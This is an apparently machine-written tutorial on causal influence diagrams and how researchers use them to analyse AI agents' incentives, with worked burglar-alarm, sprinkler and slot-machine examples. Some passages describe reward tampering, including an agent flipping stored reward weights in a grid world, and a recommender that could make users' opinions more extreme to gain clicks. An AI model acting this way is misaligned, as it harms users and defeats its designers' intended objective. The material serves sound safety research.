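# Causal influence diagrams and the incentives of AI agents

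## Causal graphs, interventions and reward-driven agents

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows an agent's decision, the agent's goal and the other variables that matter, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to do well on some objective, such as a person or a program that plays video games. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to work out, ideally before anyone builds the system, what an agent with a given goal and setting would benefit from knowing or changing.

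In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He wants green grass without wasting water. The weather forecast is useful to him because he can leave the sprinkler off when rain is coming, but knowing whether the newspaper has arrived is not. He would also benefit from controlling the weather, but he can't affect it, whereas he can affect the grass with the sprinkler. All of this follows from his goal and from what influences what, without any need to know how he thinks. This makes the method attractive for AI systems whose inner workings are obscure.

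Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, applies the same reasoning to a system that picks posts for a user to get clicks. Posts can shift the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system might get more clicks by making the user's opinions more extreme and the clicks more predictable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) set out much of the current theory of such cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

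### The burglar alarm

Causal modelling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. The version used in incentive research is largely the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) introduces this version with an example adapted from Pearl. Everitt and Hutter later replaced that technical report with a paper on reward tampering.

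A burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house's alarm. When the alarm sounds, the security company calls the owner. A causal graph of this situation has four nodes, with arrows from Burglar and Earthquake to Alarm and from Alarm to Call. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. X is then a "parent" of Y, and any node that can be reached by following arrows from X is a "descendant" of X. (Everitt and Hutter also make some nodes and arrows dashed, to mark what is unobserved or unknown.) The absence of an arrow from Burglar to Call means that a burglar can affect the call only through the alarm.

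The second form is a set of structural equations, one for each variable:

- Burglar = f_B(ω_B)
- Earthquake = f_E(ω_E)
- Alarm = f_A(Burglar, Earthquake, ω_A)
- Call = f_C(Alarm, ω_C)

Each f is a fixed rule. Each ω is a random noise term, independent of the others, that stands for whatever the model leaves out. Given values for all the noise terms, every variable follows. To have numbers to work with, suppose that a burglar comes on 1 percent of nights and an earthquake, independently, on 1 percent. The alarm sounds if either happens and the device is working, which it is 90 percent of the time. The company calls if the alarm sounds and someone is at the desk, which is 80 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.)

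The same content also fits into a product of conditional probabilities, with one factor per variable and each factor conditional only on that variable's parents. With each variable shortened to its initial, it reads:

P(B, E, A, C) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(C | A)

A night with a burglar, no earthquake, an alarm and a call therefore has probability 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.7 percent.

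*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from the model. The graph gives only the structure, and a model adds the numbers, so very many models share one graph. Tests for incentives use only the graph, so they can show whether an incentive is possible in at least one model with that structure or in none.

### Seeing and doing

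In 10,000 nights of the invented model, a burglar comes on 100 nights and an earthquake strikes on 100. One night has both, so 199 nights have a cause for alarm. The alarm goes off on nine-tenths of those, or about 179 nights, and a burglar is present on about 90 of them. An owner who sees the alarm on should therefore raise the probability of a burglar from 1 percent to about 50 percent.

Now suppose that the owner switches the alarm on by hand. The probability of a burglar stays at 1 percent, since pressing the button is no evidence of a break-in. Pearl's do-operator expresses the difference. To compute the effect of do(Alarm = on), one deletes the factor for Alarm from the product and puts "on" wherever Alarm appears in the remaining factors:

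P(B, E, C | do(A = on)) = P(B) × P(E) × P(C | A = on)

In the graph, this means cutting the arrows that lead into Alarm. The arrow out of Alarm remains, and the company doesn't know what set the alarm off, so the probability of a call is 80 percent in both cases.

Data alone is not enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. In Carey's example, a sprinkler runs half the time, and the lawn's health matches the sprinkler's state 90 percent of the time. These frequencies fit a graph in which the sprinkler influences the grass and one in which the grass influences the sprinkler equally well. Seeing healthy grass raises the chance that the sprinkler is running to 90 percent. Laying healthy turf leaves that chance at 50 percent, but this follows only if the arrow points from the sprinkler to the grass.

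This gap can mislead a machine that learns by watching. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and a second treatment to everyone else. Age, distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, also affects recovery. Patients below 0.4 recover on the first treatment, and those below a somewhat lower cut-off, say 0.3, recover on the second. In the clinic's records, nobody on the first treatment recovers, because they are all old, while 37.5 percent of those on the second do. Yet if the clinic gave everyone the first treatment, 40 percent would recover, compared with 30 percent if it gave everyone the second. Software that chose the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would therefore pick the worse one.

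### When one variable is informative about another

Influence runs only forwards along an arrow, but information can travel in both directions, as the alarm and the burglar show. Whether one variable can be informative about another, given what is already known, is a question that the graph answers through a test called d-separation. Consider every path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and let Z be the set of variables whose values are known. Z blocks a path if the path contains any of these:

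- a chain, X → W → Y, with W in Z;
- a fork, X ← W → Y, with W in Z;
- a collider, X → W ← Y, with neither W nor any descendant of W in Z.

If Z blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables. Otherwise they are d-connected.

On the alarm graph, the only path from Burglar to Call is the chain through Alarm, so once the owner knows that the alarm sounded, the call gives no further information about the burglar. Everitt and Hutter create a fork in a variant of the graph by adding a neighbour who also calls when the alarm goes off. The two calls tend to occur together, but given the state of the alarm, neither is evidence about the other.

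The collider is less intuitive. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, and the path between them through Alarm is blocked when nothing else is known. Learning that the alarm sounded opens the path. The owner now puts the probability of a burglar at about 50 percent. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which explains the alarm, and in the invented model the probability of a burglar falls back to 1 percent. Learning of the call would also open the path, since Call is a descendant of Alarm.

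If two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every model with that graph. If they are d-connected, the theorem guarantees dependence in at least one model, and Carey notes that they are dependent in almost all of them. For example, an alarm whose sensor ignored burglars would still fit the graph, but the alarm would then be no evidence of a break-in. The graph can therefore prove independence but show only that dependence is possible, and every later result has the same limit.

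### What would have happened otherwise

Some questions are counterfactual: they concern what would have happened if something had been different, rather than what one sees or does. Suppose a burglar came, the alarm sounded and the company called. Would the company have called if the burglar had stayed away?

We can answer this with the structural equations in three steps. First, we use the facts to update the noise terms. Since the alarm sounded and the call came, the device was working and someone was at the desk. Second, we replace the equation for Burglar with "no". Third, we solve the equations again with the updated noise. Without a burglar, only an earthquake could have set off the alarm, and the probability of an earthquake is still 1 percent, so the answer is 1 percent. The interventional question, which asks about an arbitrary night on which someone keeps burglars away, has the answer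 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 percent. The counterfactual probability is higher because we know that the device was working and someone was at the desk on this particular night.

A variable's potential response is the value it takes when one equation is replaced and the noise stays fixed. For example, Call with the subscript "Burglar = no" denotes the value Call would have taken without the burglar.

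Counterfactual questions cannot always be answered from a causal graph and experiments alone. Carey illustrates this with two sprinkler models, given here with rounder numbers. In the first, 90 percent of lawns thrive only when watered and 10 percent only when left dry. In the second, 80 percent thrive only when watered, 10 percent always thrive and 10 percent never do. Experiments cannot distinguish the models, because in both, 90 percent of lawns are healthy when watered and 10 percent when left dry. Now suppose the sprinkler runs half the time, and we know only that a particular lawn is healthy. The probability that it would be healthy had the sprinkler been on is 90 percent in the first model and 100 percent in the second. Critics object to counterfactual questions because answering them requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Some definitions of incentives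 depend on such questions.

One further construction puts a counterfactual inside another. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a drug that causes headaches, so that patients on it take aspirin, which may itself alter the drug's effect on the disease. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only alongside aspirin. Would the drug help if it did not change the patient's aspirin habit? To find out, give the drug but hold aspirin at the level that the patient would have chosen without it:

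Recovery with subscripts (drug = yes, aspirin = Aspirin with subscript (drug = no))

The inner term evaluates to no aspirin, so the patient does not recover. This is a nested counterfactual, a potential response in which one variable is set to its own potential response under a different intervention. It blocks one causal path and leaves the others intact, which is useful when an action can reach a goal by several paths and only some are desirable.

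### Agents that learn from reward

Many of the agents in this literature are reinforcement learners, programs that try actions and adjust their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers usually model their situation as a Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines this as a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and an expected reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1 for each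 step of delay.

An agent and its environment influence each other continually, but the graph has no cycles because each time step has its own nodes. State 0 and action 1 point to state 1, state 1 and action 2 point to state 2, and so on.

Bareinboim and colleagues use structural equations to describe such a process in a shop. The state is whether the stock is full, the action is whether to reorder, and the reward is the day's profit. A human manager runs the shop at first. Putting a program in charge is an intervention that replaces the equation for the manager's ordering with the program's policy and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing an action and intervening to set it again give different predictions, because a hidden disturbance affects both the manager's order and the next day's stock. When the stock is empty and the manager is observed not to order, the stock is full the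 next day 10 percent of the time. When the program withholds the order on an empty day, the stock is full the next day 82 percent of the time. The example is artificial, since the disturbance occurs on nine days in ten, but it shows that a program planning its own actions needs the 82 percent figure, not the 10 percent found in records of the manager's days.

Often the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, it receives only an observation that depends on the state, and it has to keep track of which state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The robot knows that it starts in one of the other three cells, which all look alike, so it gives each a probability of one-third. Its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. After trying twice to move east without seeing the goal, it should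 assign a probability of about 74 percent to the easternmost cell.

Everitt and Hutter build on this version. In their graph, each state depends on the previous state and the latest action. The state causes a percept, which contains an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its next action based on its policy and the history of actions and percepts. They score a policy π by its expected utility under do(π), where a reinforcement learner's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards.

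In the graph, the reward is an event in the world with its own causes, including the agent's actions. An agent that maximises the reward signal can therefore gain from any action that raises it, including one that triggers the signal directly without completing the intended task.

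## Solid and dashed marks: what is observed and what is known

An agent's best choice depends on which variables it can observe and which causal links it knows, but a plain causal graph doesn't show either. Everitt and Hutter therefore add two marks to the standard notation. A node has a solid outline if the variable is observed and a dashed outline if it is unobserved, or "latent". An arrow is solid if the causal link is known and dashed if it is unknown or only partly known.

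In this version of the alarm graph, Alarm and Call have solid outlines because the owner hears the alarm and answers the phone. Burglar and Earthquake have dashed outlines. The arrow from Alarm to Call is solid, but the arrows from Burglar and Earthquake to Alarm are dashed because the owner doesn't know exactly what sets the alarm off.

A link can be known even if it is unreliable. In the invented model, the company responds to only 80 percent of alarms, but an owner who knows that figure can draw the arrow solid. Someone who knew all the model's figures would draw every arrow solid and still not know whether there was a burglar in the house.

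Nodes and arrows are marked independently. Alarm is a solid node with dashed arrows coming in. The corridor robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe cannot see which cell it is in but knows exactly how often its moves go wrong, so its graph has dashed nodes joined by solid arrows. Someone trying a new board game sees every piece but has yet to learn the rules, so that graph has solid nodes and dashed arrows.

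### Observed by whom?

Whether a variable is observed depends on who is observing. The marks in the alarm graph show what the owner can see, so the burglar is unobserved even though the burglar knows he is there. In Everitt and Hutter's graphs of AI systems, the marks show what the agent can see.

Two set-ups show the difference between solid and dashed nodes. In one, programmers write a reward function, which is a program that turns the agent's observations into a reward. Its node is solid because the agent may in principle have access to the source code. In the other, a person gives rewards using a remote control with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The nodes for the person and for what the person observes are both dashed because the agent has no source code to read, though it may eventually learn how the person gives rewards.

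The solid outline on the reward function therefore shows what the agent could find out, which may be more than it has looked up. Assuming that the agent knows all of this is cautious if the concern is that it will exploit a flaw in the function, but optimistic if the design needs the agent to consult the function, as one of Everitt and Hutter's proposals does.

The point of view is less consistent for arrows. Everitt and Hutter use dashed arrows for the agent's uncertainty about its environment, but they also dash the arrows for tampering on the grounds that known ways to tamper are easy to prevent. That reason concerns the designers' knowledge rather than the agent's.

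A solid outline also does not show when the agent sees the variable. An owner who must decide before the phone rings whether to rush home has not yet seen Call, although its node is solid. Influence diagrams show this timing with an arrow into the decision from each variable the agent sees before deciding.

### Turning an unknown rule into an unknown variable

Nobody can calculate with a dashed arrow, because it marks a gap in the model. Everitt and Hutter fill the gap by making the unknown rule a variable in its own right. The equation for the alarm was:

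Alarm = f_A(Burglar, Earthquake, ω_A)

Suppose the owner does not know which rule f_A is. The first step is to add a dashed node, also called f_A, whose value is a rule. Leaving the noise aside, there are four combinations of burglar and earthquake, and the alarm can sound or stay silent in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. One is "sound if either happens", another is "sound only for burglars", and another is "never sound". The second step is to draw an arrow from f_A to Alarm. The third is to replace the equation:

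Alarm = f_known(Burglar, Earthquake, f_A, ω_A) = f_A(Burglar, Earthquake, ω_A)

The new rule, f_known, takes a rule as its third input and applies it to the other inputs. f_known itself is trivially known, so all the arrows into Alarm can now be solid. The owner knows no more than before, but the uncertainty is now about the value of a latent node, so the ordinary rules of probability apply to it.

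For example, suppose the owner thinks the rules "sound if either happens" and "sound only for burglars" are equally likely, and knows that the device works 90 percent of the time. One night there is an earthquake and no burglar, and the alarm stays silent. Silence had a probability of 10 percent under the first rule and was certain under the second, so the probability of the second rule rises from 50 percent to 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

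A node such as f_A is a function node. Everitt and colleagues use the same construction in their 2019 paper on understanding agent incentives, where they call the extra node Θ. They add it so that the theory can cover agents that still have something to learn. The theory assumes that an agent can choose the best policy, so the agent must know how the variables in the model depend on one another, which would seem to leave it nothing to learn. With Θ in the graph, the agent can know the whole model, including how likely each value of Θ is, without knowing which value is true.

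To redraw a dashed arrow as a function node, the modeller has to supply a prior probability for each value of Θ and specify fully how the affected variable depends on its parents for each value. The dashed arrow requires neither, so redrawing it adds assumptions.

### Why the inputs do not point to the rule

Burglar and Earthquake point into Alarm, not into f_A as readers used to flow charts may expect, because in a causal graph an arrow from Burglar to f_A would mean that the burglar changes the rule. A burglar who cuts the wire does this by changing the value of f_A to "never sound", whereas one who trips the sensor acts on Alarm. Drawing the inputs into Alarm lets the graph show these two effects with different arrows.

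Everitt and Hutter's own reason for pointing the inputs to the effect is that it keeps the function node small. If the inputs pointed to the function node, its value would have to record the state of every input as well as the rule. A reward function computes a reward at every time step, so its node would have to hold the inputs from every step. When the inputs point to the effect, the function node has an arrow to each reward, and each observation has an arrow directly to the reward that depends on it.

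Any arrow into a function node then stands for a change to the rule. This is why Everitt and Hutter, when they set out to analyse an agent, first make a node of every causal relationship that the agent can change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is:

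Reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are 1 for Θ_diamond and −1 for Θ_rock. But these two numbers are stored on squares of the grid, and the agent can flip one between −1 and 1 by standing on its square. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended values give a reward of −1. If the agent flips Θ_rock, the same diamond and rocks give a reward of 3. A standard Markov decision process would treat the two squares as part of the state, like the positions of the rocks, and would not mark flipping a number as tampering. Separate nodes for the reward function distinguish tampering from other changes to the state.

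*Discovering Agents* (2022) later extends the idea to every variable, pairing each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable that sets the rule for how it depends on its parents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) keeps this pairing and notes an earlier version by Dawid (2002) in which the mechanism nodes have no parents, so a rule can be unknown but nothing in the graph can change it. When mechanisms can influence one another, the graph can also show one rule responding to another. For example, the owner may stop relying on the alarm after learning that it doesn't respond to burglars.

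### One hidden node for the whole environment

An agent that has just started learning may be unsure of nearly every rule in its environment, and a function node for each would clutter the diagram. Everitt and Hutter combine all these unknown rules into a single latent node, μ, which stands for the true environment. They usually don't draw μ, but readers can infer it from the dashed arrows. The node μ is a parent of every node with an incoming dashed arrow and of every root (a node without parents), since the agent may not know how likely the roots' values are either. In the alarm graph, μ would point to Burglar, Earthquake and Alarm, but not to Call.

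Everitt and Hutter are slightly inconsistent about which nodes μ points to. In the main text of their report, it points only to nodes with incoming dashed arrows, but an appendix adds the root nodes. Even the appendix's rule needs an exception for the agent's policy, which also has no parents in the diagram but is not part of the environment.

The agent does not know the value of μ. It has a collection of hypotheses, each written ν, and each ν gives a full set of probabilities for how the environment behaves. The agent also has a prior probability ξ(ν) for each hypothesis. Its probability for any event X is the average over all of them:

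ξ(X) = Σ_ν ξ(ν) × ν(X)

The collection can be very large, such as every environment that a computer could simulate. Everitt and Hutter do not usually require it to include the true environment. If the true environment is missing, no amount of experience will lead the agent to assign it any probability, although a similar hypothesis may predict well enough.

### How the missing node misleads

Leaving out a common cause is risky because d-separation is reliable only if the graph includes every variable that influences two or more others. The simplest case is an agent with one state and one action, like a gambler with a single slot machine. Each play gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent knows that the machine's probability of paying out is fixed at either 0.9 or 0.1, and it considers the two equally likely.

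The probability that the first play pays out is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Suppose it does. The agent now updates its belief about the machine:

P(generous machine | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

The probability that the second play also pays out is therefore:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After a failure it would have been 0.18. The first reward is thus strong evidence about the second.

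The short drawing, without μ, points to the opposite conclusion. Once the states and actions are known, every path in it between the first reward and the second is blocked, so the two rewards appear to be d-separated. With μ restored there is also a fork, from μ to each reward. It stays open because the agent does not know μ. Everitt and Hutter warn of this and give the general calculation, in which h is everything the agent has seen up to the second reward:

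P(r₂ | h) = Σ_μ μ(r₂ | s₂, a₂) × P(μ | h)

Here r₂, s₂ and a₂ are the second reward, state and action. In each term, the first factor depends only on the current state and action, as the short drawing shows. The earlier reward affects the second factor, which is the agent's belief about which environment it is in. The rewards would be independent to an observer who already knew which machine it was.

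Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 instead of playing a second time. If it ignores the first result, a second play is worth 0.5 on average, so it takes the 0.6. If it uses the first result, it plays again after a success, for an expected 0.82, and takes the 0.6 after a failure. This averages 0.71, a gain of 0.11, yet anyone who relied on the short drawing would conclude that the agent had no use for the first result.

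The same rule applies to the roots, Burglar and Earthquake. They were independent in the original alarm graph, but they are d-connected if μ is a parent of both. An owner who does not know whether the house is in a quiet town or a rough one on a fault line should therefore treat a burglary as some evidence of earthquakes.

The diagrams in the reward-tampering paper show the latent nodes, at least at first. Everitt and colleagues draw one Markov decision process with known rules and one with unknown rules. In the first, the agent chooses each action based only on the current state. In the second, they add separate latent nodes for the transition rule and the reward rule, and let the agent use all its earlier states, actions and rewards, because these carry information about the hidden rules.

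They then drop the node for the transition rule to keep later diagrams simple. Those diagrams have no dashed causal arrows, so nothing reminds the reader that the node is missing, but it can still matter. One of their results is that, under certain conditions, a particular kind of agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. According to a footnote, if the transition node is put back, the result also requires that this node and the reward function not influence each other or share a cause.

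Everitt and Hutter still prefer the concise drawing, the one with dashed arrows, for complex environments. The last sentence of their appendix on the subject appears to contain a slip, since it recommends the "more concise representation" but refers to the drawing that includes μ.

### Merging nodes instead of deleting them

Diagrams also become unreadable when they include too much of what is known. Deleting the nodes that do not matter to the question makes them easier to read but often damages the causal structure. Everitt and Hutter show why with the version of the alarm graph that includes the neighbour.

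Suppose the neighbour, like the company, responds to 80 percent of alarms, and a burglar is in the house. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9, so the neighbour calls with probability 0.72. If the company has already called, the alarm must have sounded, and the probability that the neighbour calls rises to 0.8. If we delete Alarm from the graph, the two calls are still related, even when the owner knows about burglars and earthquakes, so the graph must still connect them. But an arrow from one call to the other would be wrong, because stopping the company from calling would not stop the neighbour.

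Everitt and Hutter conclude that no good causal representation remains, which is true if graphs can use only ordinary arrows. Evans (2014) explains in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* that statisticians commonly use a two-headed arrow to show that two variables share a hidden cause. Here, it would join the two calls. Evans also proves that graphs whose edges each join only two nodes cannot represent every case, however many kinds of edge they use. For example, if three neighbours hear one alarm, two-headed arrows between each pair would represent three separate hidden causes. Evans therefore introduces edges that can join three or more nodes.

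Everitt and Hutter merge nodes instead. They combine Alarm and Earthquake into a single node, Alarm′, whose value is the pair (Alarm, Earthquake). The merged node takes over all the outside parents and children of the two originals, so Burglar points to Alarm′ and Alarm′ points to both calls. Given Alarm′, the calls are independent, as they should be. The probabilities also carry over:

P(Alarm′ | Burglar) = P(Earthquake) × P(Alarm | Burglar, Earthquake)

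The last factor in the formula printed in their report is P(Alarm | Burglar), which leaves out the earthquake's effect on the alarm. In the invented model, on a night without a burglar, the correct formula gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, for both an earthquake and an alarm, while the printed formula gives a probability a hundred times smaller.

The choice between merging and deleting nodes can affect more than a diagram's appearance. Tikka, Helske and Karvanen (2021), in *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams*, describe a graph in which researchers can calculate the effect of one variable on another from observational data. This remains possible after merging two of the other nodes, but not after treating either of them as unobserved.

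Merging can produce a node that is only half observed, and the convention has no mark for that. Alarm′ is an example, since the owner hears the alarm but does not see the earthquake. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues, 2026) does not allow unobserved nodes in a merger, because it would be unclear whether the result counted as observed. Merging can also create a cycle. For example, combining Burglar and Call would produce a node that both causes the alarm and results from it.

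A merger can also make the graph show an influence that does not exist. Suppose the graph includes a radio report that depends only on the earthquake. After Earthquake and Alarm are merged, a path runs from Burglar through Alarm′ to the radio report, which wrongly implies that a break-in could affect the report. Tabell and colleagues rule out both cycles and false paths by requiring that, before the merger, a directed path already runs through the group from every outside parent to every outside child. Without the radio report, merging Earthquake and Alarm meets this condition because Burglar already reaches both calls through Alarm, but with the report it fails because Burglar has no path to the report.

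False paths are a less dangerous error than false independence. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) restates a theorem of Anand and others that if a merged graph has no cycles, any d-separation in it also holds in every detailed graph it could have come from. Similarly, merging can add directed paths but cannot remove one that connects two nodes outside the group. If a merged diagram has no path from an agent's action to its reward function, the action cannot affect that function in the detailed version either. If there is a path, it may be as spurious as the one from the burglar to the radio, and only the detailed graph can show whether it is real.

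## How influence diagrams mark decisions, goals and observations

Influence diagrams show which variable an agent chooses, what it is trying to achieve, and what it sees before each decision. Solid and dashed marks show only what the agent can see and which causal links it knows.

### From advising people to predicting machines

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that uses probabilities and stated preferences to help people make hard choices. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The Gulf had too many scenarios for the usual tool, a decision tree, which has a separate branch for every combination of choices and events. With ten yes-or-no variables, a tree has 1,024 end points, whereas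 an influence diagram has ten nodes. The analysts wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates, and found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another.

SRI's *Software Development for Decision Analysis* records that by 1974 a group at the research institute was developing computer aids to decision making for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Miller and four colleagues, including Ronald Howard and James Matheson, described influence diagrams in a 1976 report under the same contract. Howard and Matheson then wrote the standard account, which researchers usually cite from a 1984 collection. Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005) notes that readers had to track down a 1981 technical report until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed the article in 2005.

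Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes a costly mistake that a graph makes easy to see. All the bids for a contract depend on the same unknown value, so a company that outbids everyone else has probably overestimated it. A 1956 model of contract bidding assumed instead that once a company knew its own bid, its rivals' bids gave it no further information about the contract's value. Oil companies lost many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases before three analysts published a corrected model in 1971. The corrected graph has an arrow from the contract's value to each bid.

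In these cases, the analyst draws the diagram to help someone make a decision. In *Agent Incentives*, researchers instead draw the decision problem that an AI system faces to predict what the system will do. They calculate the best decision in the same way but are interested in different results. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain that earlier researchers mostly looked for observations that a decision maker could ignore, because this speeds up the search for the best policy. Researchers who study incentives also want to know which unobserved variables the agent would benefit from seeing.

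Predicting a system's behaviour from an influence diagram requires the assumption that the system acts as though it were maximising the goal in the diagram. Advice does not require this assumption, because good advice is useful even to someone who would not have found the best choice alone. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, defend the assumption with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as an agent with a goal when this predicts its behaviour well. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". For example, a system that has finished training may receive no reward, yet still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. The goal in a diagram therefore need not correspond to any physical quantity in the machine. They accept that this approach can miss some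 safety problems, such as inputs designed to trick an imperfect system.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a causal graph with three kinds of node:

- decision nodes, usually squares or rectangles, for what the agent chooses;
- utility nodes, usually diamonds, for what the agent tries to make as large as possible (if there are several, it maximises their sum);
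- all other variables, usually circles or rounded boxes, which some authors call chance nodes and others structure nodes.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. It shows what the agent sees when it makes that decision. The decision can depend only on this information and deliberate randomness. All other arrows show causal influence.

For example, suppose the owner of the house with the burglar alarm is at work and must decide whether to go home. If we leave out the alarm and the earthquake to keep the diagram small, it has four nodes. An arrow runs from Burglar to Call, and a dotted arrow runs from Call to the square node Go home. Arrows also run from Burglar and Go home to a diamond node, Outcome.

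To calculate anything, we also need the rules and probabilities. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), supplies them. *Agent Incentives* defines it as a combination of four things:

M = ⟨G, E, F, P⟩

G is the CID and E is a set of random noise terms, one for each variable. For every variable except the decisions, F contains a function that gives the variable's value in terms of its parents and its noise term. P is the probability distribution of the noise terms, which are independent of one another.

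The decision has no function until the agent chooses one. That function is the policy, π:

Go home = π(Call, ω_D)

The noise term ω_D lets the agent randomise its decision. Once the policy is in place, every variable has a function, so the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model. We can then use it to work out interventions and counterfactuals as before.

Suppose going home costs the owner 10, and a burglary costs 100 unless the owner goes home, which prevents the loss. In the invented alarm model, the company calls on 72 percent of nights with a burglar and 0.72 percent of nights without one. The owner has two options in each of two situations, so there are four policies that don't use randomness:

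| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Never go home | −1.00 |
| Always go home | −10.00 |
| Go home only after a call | −0.42 |
| Go home only if there is no call | −10.58 |

The best policy is to go home only after a call. The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. With ten yes-or-no observations, a choice between two options allows 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, so decision analysts benefit from knowing which observations they can drop.

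Definitions of a CID differ on whether arrows can leave utility nodes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues allow this (and draw utility nodes as octagons), while *Agent Incentives* does not. The difference matters for agents that learn from their rewards, because such an agent must see each reward before choosing its next action, which requires an arrow from the reward to the next decision. Under the stricter definition, a modeller can split the reward in two, with an ordinary node for the signal the agent sees and a utility node that copies its value.

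### What "causal" adds

In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow between two chance nodes may mean only that knowing one can change the probability of the other, not that one causes the other. Howard later adopted the term "relevance" for this relationship, according to a textbook appendix titled *Influence Diagrams*.

If the aim is to advise the owner, the arrow between Burglar and Call can point either way. If we reverse it and adjust the probabilities to match, there is a call on 1.4 percent of nights, and the probability of a burglar is 50 percent after a call and 0.28 percent without one. Each of the four policies has the same expected utility as before, so the advice is the same.

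The arrow's direction matters if we ask what the owner could gain by controlling the phone. If the owner cuts the line, no call comes. Reading the reversed arrow as causal, we would calculate that this reduces the probability of a burglar from 1 percent to 0.28 percent. The owner could then stay at work every night for an expected utility of −0.28, better than the −0.42 from answering calls, and we would wrongly conclude that the owner had a reason to cut the line. With the arrow in the correct direction, the probability of a burglar stays at 1 percent and the owner's expected utility falls to −1.

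Carey describes three kinds of model, each covering more causal questions than the one before. An ordinary influence diagram gives the effects of a policy choice on the decisions and their descendants, but not the effects of intervening on other variables. A CID with probabilities adds those effects, and a SCIM adds counterfactuals. *Agent Incentives* notes that its results about which information is useful also hold in diagrams that are not causal. In the alarm example, the call is equally useful to the owner whichever way the arrow points.

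Some decision analysts were wary of interventions on arbitrary variables. According to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) asked what it would mean, for instance, to intervene on someone's sex. Heckerman and Shachter proposed adding an explicit decision node for each possible intervention. Their diagrams then need to be causal only in the sense that any variable a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. With these nodes, the modeller must specify who could change a variable and how, but each new question about control may require a new node. In a CID, all the arrows are causal, so a researcher can ask about control of any variable without redrawing the diagram.

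A second dispute concerns counterfactuals. To answer counterfactual questions, Heckerman and Shachter required every descendant of a decision to be a deterministic function of its parents. Dawid (2002) objected that modellers would have to invent functions they knew nothing about, and that their choice could change the answer. The two sprinkler models described earlier illustrate this, since they give the same predictions for every experiment but different accounts of what would have happened to a particular lawn. *Agent Incentives* nevertheless credits Dawid with the original version of the SCIM, which he called a "functional influence diagram". His objection affects definitions of incentives that use counterfactuals, but not those that only compare expected utilities.

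### Observation belongs to a decision

In the 2018 convention, each variable has either a solid or a dashed outline, which stays the same for every decision. In a CID, an arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable when making that decision, so the same variable can be visible for one decision and hidden for another.

Suppose the owner decides in the morning whether to lock the jewellery in a safe, and in the afternoon whether to go home. Call has an arrow into the afternoon decision but not the morning one. Burglar has no arrow into either, because the owner never sees the burglar before deciding. The owner can still know something about Burglar, since a call is evidence of a burglar.

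To turn a 2018 graph into a CID, we first mark which nodes are decisions and utilities. We then draw an arrow from each solid node to every decision the agent makes after seeing that variable, which requires knowing when the agent sees it. Dashed nodes get no arrows into decisions. We replace each dashed arrow with an ordinary one and add a hidden function node for the unknown rule. According to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, the earlier approach needed separate theorems to establish an agent's incentives, whereas we can read possible incentives from the graph of a CID.

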